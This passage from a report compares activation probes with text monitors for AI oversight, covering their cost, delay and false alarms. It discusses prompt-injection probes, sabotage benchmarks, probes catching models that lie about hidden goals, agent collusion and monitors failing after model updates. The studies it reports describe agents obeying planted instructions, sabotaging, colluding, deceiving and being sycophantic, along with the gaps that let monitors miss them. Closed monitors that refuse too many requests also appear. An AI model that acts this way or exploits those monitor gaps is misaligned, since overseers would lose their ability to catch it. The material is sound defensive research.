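The table applies this formula to a probe that uses one ten-thousandth as much computing as the text monitor that follows it. It shows the computing used relative to running the text monitor on everything.

| Share of requests escalated | Cost of the cascade | Saving |
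|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 99-fold |
| 3% | 3.01% | 33-fold |
| 5.5% | 5.51% | 18-fold |
| 8% | 8.01% | 12-fold |
| 10% | 10.01% | 10-fold |
| 30% | 30.01% | 3.3-fold |

A probe that needed less computing would hardly change these results, but a more accurate one could save a lot of computing because it would escalate fewer requests. If the text monitor is as large as the model it watches, running it on every request could double the computing the service needs. In that case, the middle column also gives the overhead as a share of the model's own computing.

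The formula assumes that escalated requests are about as long as the rest. A text monitor needs at least as much computation for a 900,000-token prompt as for 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a probe that often gives uncertain results on long prompts will save less computation than the table shows.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much. By the formula, this cascade would escalate about 2% of prompts to Flash. In their main chart, the lowest-error cascade escalates 8% of prompts, but an appendix describing the same cascade gives about 3%. The one-fiftieth figure may refer to a cheaper cascade with a slightly higher error, or the escalated prompts may have been short. The saving could plausibly be between 12-fold and 50-fold.

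To choose which prompts to escalate, the researchers start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of its score range, starting with those where the handover adds the least error per language-model call saved. The error can fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. A developer whose fixed budget falls between two threshold settings might choose randomly between them for each request. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by repeating a request until it gets the more lenient setting, though their lowest-error cascade doesn't need randomness.

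Anthropic's results can be used to check the formula, because Cunningham and colleagues publish both the share of traffic escalated and the compute used. In their earlier cascade of two text monitors, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the second monitor's compute set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, as the paper reports. The final system replaced the first stage with a probe that escalated 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the total to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction, which also matches the paper.

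The final system used about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier on its own. Updating the text monitor and the software around it accounted for a threefold reduction, and everything else, including the probe and the cascade, accounted for the remaining reduction of roughly 14-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 3.5% as much computing as their version of the previous generation. They note that Anthropic's original paper on that generation reported a 23% increase in computing. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the final system adds about 0.8% to the computing needed to run Claude. This is a rough estimate, because the systems protected different models and the 23% comes from the original implementation, not their version.

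In a laboratory test on recorded jailbreak attempts, a similar cascade matched or beat its text monitor with a hundredth of the computing. The formula implies that it escalated at most about 1% of exchanges. The 5.5% in production is a better guide to how much computing a developer would need, because it comes from real traffic and a threshold that Anthropic chose for deployment.

The savings shrink when the probe is weaker. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best text monitor. They suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, at which it detects many more. At least 20% to 40% of harmless traffic then goes to the second stage, so even a probe that uses a millionth of a text monitor's compute reduces the total only about 2.5-fold to 5-fold.

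McKenzie and colleagues tested a different escalation rule, which sends the cases closest to the median probe score to the text monitor and averages the two scores. The rule worked well across a range of budgets, but half the conversations in their test data were high-stakes. Almost everything in ordinary traffic is harmless, including the median case, so the rule would use most of its budget on requests that don't need checking.

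### OpenAI's 20%

In its August post, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own training and testing takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, and says that the figure varies substantially between workloads. The estimate covers the whole multistage system, including the automated investigators.

If OpenAI's classifiers resemble the probes described above, nearly all of the 20% would come from the investigators. OpenAI could reach that figure by sending a fifth of all activity to investigators that use as much computing as the original run, or 2% to investigators that use ten times as much. The company hasn't published what share of activity it escalates or how much computing each stage uses, so outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to its actual practice.

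The 20% is a share of monitored computing only. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing that is. A spokesperson said the cost relates to internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers.

The two companies' systems do different tasks, so the gap between 20% and the rough 0.8% for Anthropic doesn't show that one company's monitoring is more efficient. Anthropic's system checks for help with weapons of mass destruction in exchanges that are mostly unrelated to them. OpenAI's investigators have to work out whether an agent with tools broke a rule somewhere in a long series of actions, which takes more reading and reasoning.

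### Acting on alarms

In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. For every million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 flags. If a person spent ten minutes on each exchange, reviewing the flags would take 83 hours. Reviewing everything the probe escalated would take more than 9,000 hours, so the second stage has to be automatic.

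An agent can multiply false alarms, because a single task gives the monitor many chances to raise one. If each of n chances has a false-positive rate p and they are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao gives the example of a 5% false-alarm rate, which becomes 40% over ten independent chances for a false alarm and 64% over twenty. In practice, the chances are rarely independent. If the same harmless feature of a task triggers every alarm, the rate for the whole task stays near 5%.

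Gao also tested whether a limit on false alarms would hold on new tasks. The agent, built on the same 7B model, read tool results containing planted instructions, and the monitor scored its activations just before its next action. Each task consisted of ten attempts, and a task counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any harmless attempt. Gao set the threshold to keep false alarms to 10% of tasks. On the test tasks, the false-alarm rate was 18.7%, so a team with enough reviewers for 10% would have had almost twice the expected work.

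Setting a reliable threshold has a cost of its own, because it takes a supply of known harmless tasks. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than α, Gao's method needs at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless tasks. That comes to 59 for a rate of 5% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. A large provider sees that many tasks in moments, though somebody still has to establish that they are harmless. A customer or an outside researcher may struggle to find enough. In one of Gao's experiments, with an agent that operated customer-management software, there were only 23, so the method produced no threshold at all.

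Gao did not measure the cost of human review or the harm from wrongly blocking an agent. Both depend heavily on the application. A chatbot user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question, but wrongly stopping an agent halfway through a software update might leave a system broken.

### Blocking, streaming and checking afterwards

The delay depends mainly on whether the service waits for the monitor.

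A blocking monitor holds back a response or action until it finishes its check. A probe adds very little delay when checking a prompt, because the activations it needs are ready once the model has processed the prompt. A text monitor has to process the prompt separately, but the provider can run it alongside the model, so that the user waits only if the monitor finishes after the model does.

In a cascade, the average delay follows the same formula as the average amount of computing. Suppose the second stage takes two seconds and the probe escalates 5.5% of requests. The average delay is then about 0.11 seconds, but about one request in 18 is delayed by the full two seconds. A provider that reported only the average would understate the delay for the users affected.

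A streaming monitor scores the response while the user is already reading it, and the service stops or pauses the text if the score gets too high. Most users notice no delay. The drawback is that some harmful text can get out first, especially if the monitor smooths its scores to avoid reacting to a single odd token. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a window of 16 tokens. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average,

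new average = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old average

where α sets how quickly the average responds. The server has to store only one number between tokens, but the average still takes several tokens to rise. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens per second, 16 tokens take about a third of a second. A provider could hold the text back for that long, which few readers would notice.

A monitoring delay of a third of a second can be too long for an agent, because a complete tool call might be only 20 or 30 tokens long. The accounts department's agent needs just one call to change a supplier's bank details. But a call does nothing until software executes it, so the service can stream the reasoning and hold only the tool calls for checking. If an agent makes 40 calls and each waits two seconds for a text monitor, the task takes 80 seconds longer. If a probe screens the calls first and escalates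 5.5% of them to the text monitor, the average added delay is 4.4 seconds per task. This works only if the probe reads the call before it leaves the server, or if the customer's software waits for the result.

Monitoring after the fact adds no delay for the user and allows slower, more thorough checks, but the agent keeps working while the checks run. OpenAI's internal rules allow an hour between a flagged concern and a decision to pause, and an agent that made one tool call every ten seconds could make 360 in that time. An hour's delay may be acceptable in a sealed training environment, where the damage stays contained, but it is much too long when the agent is making a payment.

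The provider also has to decide in advance what to keep, because the activations will otherwise be gone when someone wants to check them. It can store them, which takes 16 gigabytes per million tokens for one layer of the invented model. It can keep only the scores, but then no one can apply a new probe later. Or it can run the transcript through the model again, which takes another pass.

All the delays in seconds here are illustrative. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues report how many milliseconds their probes add on a live service or how long an escalated request waits for the second stage. OpenAI's August post gives a target time for issuing alerts but not the times OpenAI has achieved.

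## Why agents and model updates make continuing access necessary

Suppose an outside assessor spends a month at a developer's offices, reads a closed model's activations and trains a probe to detect planted instructions. A year later, the provider agrees to run that probe on the accounts department's agent. The probe now has to work on much longer runs than the assessor's test cases, on screenshots and supplier websites that nobody tested, and on whichever model the provider is serving by then. Researchers have studied these problems on open-weight models, and any one of the problems can make a probe unreliable even if its test results were excellent.

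### From token scores to one alarm per run

An agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, each with some reasoning and a tool call. A monitor that scores every token has to turn those scores into one decision about the run. A simple way is to score each step by its highest rolling-window average, much as the selected Gemini probe does for a prompt, and raise an alarm if any step's score passes the threshold. The run's score is then its highest step score, which can rise but not fall as the run gets longer.

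If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the earlier formula gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, of at least one false alarm over a harmless run of 500 independent steps. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of no more than about one false alarm in 50,000 steps.

Real steps aren't independent, because the agent processes the same web page and its own earlier reasoning again at every step. The same false-alarm rate per step could therefore produce a rate for whole runs anywhere from 0.1%, if false alarms always occurred at every step of a run together, to 50%, if no run ever had more than one. A developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on complete runs to know where in that range it falls.

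### Setting a threshold from harmless runs

Gao sets thresholds without assuming anything about how the steps are related. The method records the highest score in each of m harmless tasks and uses the r-th highest of these scores as the threshold, so r − 1 of the tasks score above it. The true false-alarm rate is uncertain because the tasks are only a sample. For continuous scores, a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1 describes this uncertainty. Gao chooses the largest r for which the 95th percentile of that distribution is within the false-alarm budget. With 100 harmless tasks and a budget of 10%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, for which the 95th percentile is 8.9%.

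Gao applied the method to four datasets. Two consist of single requests: high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, and requests that Llama-3.2-3B may or may not refuse. The other two provided the agent results mentioned earlier: AgentDojo, where tool results contain planted instructions, and ST-WebAgentBench, where agents use customer-management software in a browser.

The table shows results for probes that use only activations. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

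| Data | What the probe predicts | Negative cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Detected at 5% budget | Detected at 10% budget | Actual false alarms at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | The stakes are high | 69 | 0.94 | 50% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | The model will refuse | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
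| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail at its task | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The AgentDojo false alarms came from 14 of 75 tasks. If the 75 tasks had come from the same distribution as the ones Gao used to set the threshold, 14 or more would have raised false alarms only 0.17% of the time. The two sets probably differed in some way that affected the probe, even though they shared the same benchmark, model and attack. A firm's traffic would probably differ from an assessor's test cases much more than these two sets differed from each other.

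A high AUROC was also little help in predicting how many attacks a probe would catch, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. Another AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At the 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction, and at 10% it caught four. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks, so the study had too little data by its own standard, but two more tasks would hardly have changed the result.

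A monitor that used all the text the agent had read and written up to that point did about as well on AgentDojo as the probe in the table. At the 10% budget, it caught 22 of the 38 tasks with 15 false alarms, while the probe caught 20 with 14. A customer of a closed model can't see the agent's reasoning, so activations might add more in that setting.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent groups of harmless runs, but a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29. A monitor with no threshold never flags a run, so it avoids false alarms but also catches nothing.

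A false-alarm budget of 1% per run would require 299 harmless runs. The accounts department knows which payments were correct, so it could probably find these runs in its own records, but it doesn't have their activations. The provider has the activations or could recompute them, but it would need the department to tell it which payments were correct. An assessor who left a year ago has neither the activations nor the payment records.

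### Planted instructions in documents and screenshots

An agent is likely to encounter planted instructions in web pages, emails and other tool results. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect these instructions from the activations of eight open-weight models, the largest of which, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They used AgentDojo and labelled a step positive if the latest tool result contained an attack, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The probe reads a single activation, just before the model starts to write.

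The researchers trained the probes on 8 combinations of attack, task type and system prompt, and tested them on 16 combinations where all three were new. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, and was 0.977 for Kimi-K3. These figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the layer that did best on the same test data. The best layer was the 2nd of 32 in one model and the 38th of 78 in another, so an assessor would need activations from many layers of a new model to find a good one.

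Gao's probe scored much lower on the same benchmark, but it had to predict whether the agent would obey an attack, which is probably harder than detecting that a page contains one. Both abilities would be useful to the accounts department. A monitor that stopped the agent at every planted instruction would stop it even when it was going to ignore the instruction.

Dong and colleagues found that a model's activations can clearly indicate an attack that the model then obeys. To try to prevent this, they had the system insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning when the score from a probe of the activations passed 0.5. On a difficult set of attacks, the success rate fell from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-27B completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks, 89.7% instead of 92.4%. An outsider with only a copy of the activations couldn't insert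 the warning, because that requires changing the model's reasoning during the run.

There is much less evidence on screenshots. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that accepts images. They drew a banner with a malicious instruction on one screenshot from each of 80 recorded web tasks. The model processed the recorded steps and never operated a live website. On the 20 tasks set aside for testing, the probe distinguished screenshots with the banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

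The researchers then changed what the banner said and kept its position, font and colour the same. They did not retrain the probe.

| Banner | AUROC, this banner against clean screenshots | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | Not applicable |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

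The probe responded as strongly to gibberish as to a malicious instruction, so it had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it. On real websites, cookie notices and discount offers might trigger it constantly. It did score malicious instructions somewhat higher than harmless ones, so it may have learned something about their meaning, but the comparison included only five harmless instructions. All these results are very uncertain because there were only 20 test tasks.

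Li and colleagues found a different shortcut when they planted instructions in text. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.771 on tool results, but a classifier that used only four numbers scored 1. One of those numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, which revealed whether instructions had been planted. A probe trained on the text attacks scored 0.512 on the banners, about the same as guessing.

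Dong and colleagues discuss this criticism. In their much larger text dataset, the gap between training and test scores shrank as they added examples, which suggests the probe relied less on shortcuts. This result does not resolve the problem with screenshots. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that applies the same procedure to text and images, but the detector still needs a separate set of reference activations for each model.

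None of these studies tested a closed model. GPT-6 Astra accepts screenshots, but the detection figures described earlier from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't measure how well a probe finds instructions planted in those images. There is almost no public evidence on activation monitors for closed frontier agents that operate computers.

### Several agents on one task

A firm might use one agent to read invoices, another to check suppliers and a third to approve payments. Some of them could work together against the firm's interests while each message looks innocent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every agent and combined the results into a single score for the group.

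Combining the probes' scores is difficult because any subgroup of the agents could be colluding, and five agents can form 26 subgroups of two or more. One method uses the subgroup that best explains the scores, while another averages over all the subgroups. No method was best on every task.

The researchers trained their probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which agents used public signals to share information about the cards. On each of four open-weight models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. A text monitor using Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even when given examples from the probes' training data. The probes were less reliable when agents colluded without being told to.

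*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) offers a likely explanation. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe trained in the way Rose and colleagues describe couldn't distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own probe, whose training examples included refusing agents, scored 1.00, but only 0.61 after they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

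The researchers also gave agents a free choice about whether to collude and trained a probe on their decisions. The probe scored 0.73 without the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision itself. As a monitor, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Probes scored 0.995 when the researchers had trained the goal of colluding into the model's weights.

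The researchers set their thresholds to guarantee a certain false-alarm rate, but the guarantee failed when they reworded the agents' prompts. Mohsin and Rahman describe a way to restore it. A firm that often edits its agents' instructions would need to recheck its threshold after each significant change.

A group monitor also needs scores from every agent. If the firm uses an OpenAI model to read invoices and a Claude model to approve payments, neither provider has activations for both. The providers could each run a probe and share the scores, but they would need to agree on how to combine them.

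### When the developer changes the model

Further training can change which direction in a model's activations corresponds to, say, harmful requests, but an existing probe will keep using the old direction. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this makes probes unreliable. Duan trained probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in up to twelve ways and applied the unchanged probes to the new activations.

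Some of the updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. With four kinds of probe, six layers and five training samples for each, Duan made 2,520 comparisons.

| Update | Comparisons | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
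|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, added weights kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The results depended heavily on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of comparisons, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes for requests the model should refuse in 8%.

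AUROC understates how much model updates harm a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. Across all the updates, the median AUROC of the probes for high-stakes requests fell by only 0.014, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of high-stakes requests they detected fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points. That comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed, whereas a monitor that kept its old threshold could also start raising more false alarms.

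The updated models' activations usually still contained the relevant information. Probes that Duan retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that required no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied it before the original probe. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

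Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a fairly low bar. Many probes did much better, including those for personal information, which returned to AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Checking that the map worked requires labels, although fitting it does not.

The repair requires activations from both versions of the model. An assessor who had saved the old activations would need only the new ones, but would first have to know that the model had changed. Customers can see when a provider releases a model under a new name, but they might not notice if the provider fine-tuned the existing one.

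Duan's updates also left the model's basic design unchanged. In a new generation of models, each activation might contain more numbers than before, and the old probe would then have too few weights to compute a score.

### When the same model runs differently

Activations can vary even if the weights stay the same. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The number format also affects the activations, because formats with fewer bits round more coarsely.

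Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three open-weight models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three batch sizes and three number formats. Changing these settings altered only 0.076% of verdicts when the probes read the last token of the prompt, but 2.8% when they read the 20th token of the reply.

Most of that increase came from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model selects, which can change everything it writes afterwards. At the 20th token, 0.15% of verdicts changed where the tokens Khatri compared were the same in both runs, and 12.9% changed where they differed. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, changing only the batch size changed the 20th token in a quarter of the replies. In a 32-bit format, changing the batch size didn't change any of the compared tokens or verdicts.

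The changes went in both directions about equally often, and AUROC stayed almost the same, so the probes were stable. But they classified film reviews and spam messages, in batches of at most 16 inputs. Khatri expects safety probes with low false-positive rates to be more sensitive, because the cases they classify are harder to separate.

One different token could lead an agent to make a different tool call, after which the run may have little in common with the original. An assessor who repeats the accounts department's task therefore can't assume that the agent will do what it did the first time. To examine the original run, the assessor needs either the activations saved during that run or its complete text, including the hidden reasoning, to put through the model again.

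### Keeping an outside monitor working

An outside monitor for the accounts department would need the provider's help every time the model changed. The provider would have to give notice of the update and either run a fixed set of prompts through both versions or let the monitor's operator run them. This need not involve much data. Duan's probes read only the last token of each prompt, so at 16 kilobytes per activation, a thousand prompts would produce 16 megabytes per layer from each version.

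Labelled traffic would take longer to collect. The operator could run old transcripts through the new model to set a provisional threshold, but the new model might reason differently or choose different tools in the same situation. A reliable threshold requires new runs, which the firm has to confirm were harmless. The firm also needs examples of attacks to measure how many the monitor catches. Real attacks are hopefully rare, so it would have to stage its own, using the kinds of invoices and web pages its agent handles.

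If the agent completes ten runs a day, it takes a month to collect the 299 harmless runs needed to set a threshold with a 1% false-alarm limit. If the provider fine-tuned the model every month, each threshold would be out of date by the time it was ready.

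## What outsiders can monitor without the internals

The accounts department can start monitoring its agent without waiting for the provider. It already has all the readable text that passes between its software and the agent, and it can give this text to its own monitor. Some APIs also return token probabilities. The department can also run the finished transcript through an open-weight model and record that model's activations. None of these methods gives it the agent's hidden reasoning or the activations the agent computed during the run.

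### Text monitors

The simplest text monitor is a fixed rule. The department could block any tool call that changes a supplier's bank details until someone phones the supplier on a known number. This would stop the attack in the planted instruction, regardless of why the agent made the call. But a rule works only for actions someone thought of in advance, and an agent with a browser can do harm in too many ways to list.

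A language model can look for harm that nobody listed in advance. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that read an agent's transcript up to its latest step and score how suspicious that step is from 0 to 100. The monitors don't get the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. An API customer has slightly more information, since it usually writes the system prompt itself.

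The agents in the test had an ordinary task, and in some runs they were also told to carry out a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for this kind of sabotage, the best text monitor had an AUROC of 0.977 and the best probe on native activations had 0.987. On BashArena, which has longer runs, the scores were 0.976 and 0.980. The comparison may slightly favour the probe, because the agent's activations could reflect the instruction to sabotage. But detecting the instruction wouldn't have been enough, because the steps before an agent began its side task counted as harmless.

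The strongest closed model may not be a customer's best choice of monitor, because it may refuse too many requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues left API monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main comparison because these monitors blocked too many requests. McKenzie and colleagues also had frequent refusals when they asked models to classify risky conversations. They solved this by writing both possible verdicts themselves and comparing the probabilities the monitor assigned to them. A customer can always do this with an open-weight monitor, but many closed models don't return the probabilities.

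Text monitors can detect harmful replies better than probes can. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used two jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and compared two text monitors with four probes on the model's own activations. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made 4-billion-parameter safety classifier. The text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, and the best probe had 0.982.

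The text monitors also stayed closer to the target false-alarm rate of 5%. They flagged about 6% of safe replies, while the probes flagged between 10% and 19%, though the researchers had only 51 safe replies for setting the thresholds. But when the monitors scored replies as they appeared, a rolling-window probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe replies, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard, and caught nearly as many harmful ones.

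This test gave text monitors an advantage because a language model had labeled each reply as harmful or harmless using only the text of the request and the reply.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case where the text doesn't show whether a model is lying. Two models deny having a particular goal. One is lying, because it acquired that goal in training, and the other is telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure. A probe on the models' native activations distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its chosen threshold, it caught 94% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 3%. A text monitor gives identical text the same score, so it can do no better than guess when both models use the same words.

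### Token probabilities

Token probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different answer. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these probabilities also show that something in the prompt swayed the answer.

The researchers used two tasks. In the sycophancy task, a model reads a personal story from an online forum and answers only A or B to indicate whether its author was in the wrong. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." In the pull-request task, a software agent retrieves a proposed code change and accepts or rejects it, again with a single letter. The retrieved data contains a planted claim that a human has approved the code, along with an instruction to accept it.

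The researchers ran every case with and without the hint or note, and kept those where the model gave the answer it was being pushed towards. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the push.

A simple way to use token probabilities is to compute

margin = log p(other answer) − log p(chosen answer)

The margin is −0.20 if the model gave its chosen answer a probability of 55% and the alternative 45%, and −4.6 if it gave them 99% and 1%. A margin close to zero means the model nearly chose the other answer, so the hint could easily have changed its answer. This method requires no training and no activations.

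The method worked well for sycophancy, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 on four open-weight models. On pull requests, the AUROC was 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, little better than guessing. A customer would have to test the method on each model and task before relying on it.

A customer can also ask the model whether the hint changed its answer. Oldfield and colleagues tried this, scoring the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 for sycophancy, and was 0.46 and 0.57 for the two models tested on pull requests. For every model, these self-reports were much less useful than the probabilities of its original answers.

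Token probabilities would probably help the accounts department less. When an agent copies an account number from a web page, it is likely to assign each digit a high probability, whether the number belongs to the supplier or to an attacker. Any uncertainty would have arisen earlier, when the agent chose which source to rely on, and that choice may be in the hidden reasoning. The GPT-6 models that return probabilities do so only with reasoning off, so the department would have to turn off the agent's reasoning to get them.

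### Replay through an open-weight model

To replay a transcript, the customer formats the visible text for an open-weight model and runs the model over it once, without generating new text. A probe then scores the activations the model computes for each token. These activations show how the open-weight model processes the text, which may differ from how the closed model processed it. The replay also leaves out any hidden reasoning by the closed model, because the customer doesn't have it.

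*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents that use tools, applies this method to complete agent runs. The researchers replayed the runs through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained separate probes to detect false statements, concealment and evasive answers. Each probe scores the tokens the agent wrote, and the highest score becomes the run's score. There were few real examples of concealment or evasion, so the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write more from 12 templates in which the true facts were known. An API customer could follow the same steps without the provider's help.

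Guan and colleagues measured how well replay works when the transcripts come from a different model. They trained their probes on activations from Qwen2.5-32B, then used that model to replay transcripts from the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. The table shows AUROCs. The text monitors don't need a replay, so their scores change only because the transcripts do.

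| Monitor | Qwen2.5-32B's own transcripts, native activations | Qwen2.5-1.5B transcripts, replayed | Qwen3-4B transcripts, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

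Both text monitors beat every probe in all three columns. Their scores also fell on the smaller models' transcripts, so replay can't have caused the whole drop in the probes' scores. The rolling-window probe's score fell less than either text monitor's on the 1.5B transcripts, and about as much as Qwen3Guard's on the 4B transcripts. The mean probe's score fell far more.

The gap was wider at a fixed threshold. On the 4B transcripts, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe replies, the rolling-window probe caught 56.4% of harmful replies and the fine-tuned text monitor caught 85.3%. But the text monitor also raised more false alarms, flagging 6.8% of safe replies compared with the probe's 3.2%.

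The 4B replays included the model's full chain of thought, which a customer of a closed model would lack. The text monitors received only the prompt and reply. The chain of thought may not have helped the probes, since the researchers had trained them on ordinary prompts and replies, but it is hard to predict how the probes would have done without it.

Replay also removes the probe's computational advantage. Guan and colleagues estimate that the rolling-window probe needs about 4.5 million operations per exchange if it can reuse native activations, while Qwen3Guard needs about 3.4 trillion. But a replay must first run the text through the 32-billion-parameter model, which takes about 28 trillion operations by the same method of estimation. A customer would use roughly eight times as much computing as Qwen3Guard needs and get a less accurate monitor.

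Even so, a replayed probe can prevent a lot of harm. Guan and colleagues used one to block replies from Qwen2.5-14B after further training had weakened its safety training. The average success rate of two jailbreaks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. A firm that runs a chatbot on a closed model could block replies in the same way, since it receives each reply before its users do. A text monitor would probably work just as well. In a similar test on the 1.5B model, the text monitor Qwen3Guard matched the probe against one jailbreak and beat it against the other.

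A probe on an outside model can sometimes detect things the model gets wrong when asked directly, which is the best argument for using one. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a test in which five open-weight models reviewed Python code for security flaws. Their yes-or-no answers were right 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance, while probes on the same models' activations were right 72% to 77% of the time. The test had only 152 samples, which came from the same source as the probes' training data. The models also had no training for the task, so a fine-tuned text monitor might do as well as the probes. A firm whose agent writes code has that code, so it could try both methods.

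Hidden reasoning is harder to replace. Guan and colleagues used 1,250 runs of the Qwen3-4B reasoning model to test whether monitors could predict a harmful final reply before the model gave it. The text monitors performed near chance when they had only the prompt, with AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.513. Their AUROCs rose to 0.672 and 0.649 when they also had the chain of thought. The best probe on the replayed chain of thought reached 0.696.

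Some of that may reflect how dangerous the prompts were, so the researchers also compared runs that began with the same prompt. In those runs, the text monitors had AUROCs of 0.708 and 0.798, and the best probe had 0.611. The experiment was small, but it suggests a provider could give outsiders much of this early warning just by showing them the reasoning text. At present, a customer has to wait for the tool call or the reply.

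### How much native activations add

A replay through another model uses different weights, may use a different format, and lacks any hidden reasoning. Oldfield and colleagues isolated one part of the problem by keeping the same model and nearly the same text, then measuring how much worse a monitor performed without the original computation.

Their monitor is a LoRA adapter attached to the model being monitored. After the model gives its answer, the researchers append a question, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and switch on the adapter, which learns to answer yes or no. The adapter stays off during the conversation, so it doesn't alter the original activations. It can draw on stored results from the whole conversation, whereas a probe usually reads only one or a few layers.

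To check that the monitor could use information only in the activations, the researchers added a random vector to them with either a positive or negative sign. The text gave no clue to the sign, but the monitor learned to identify it.

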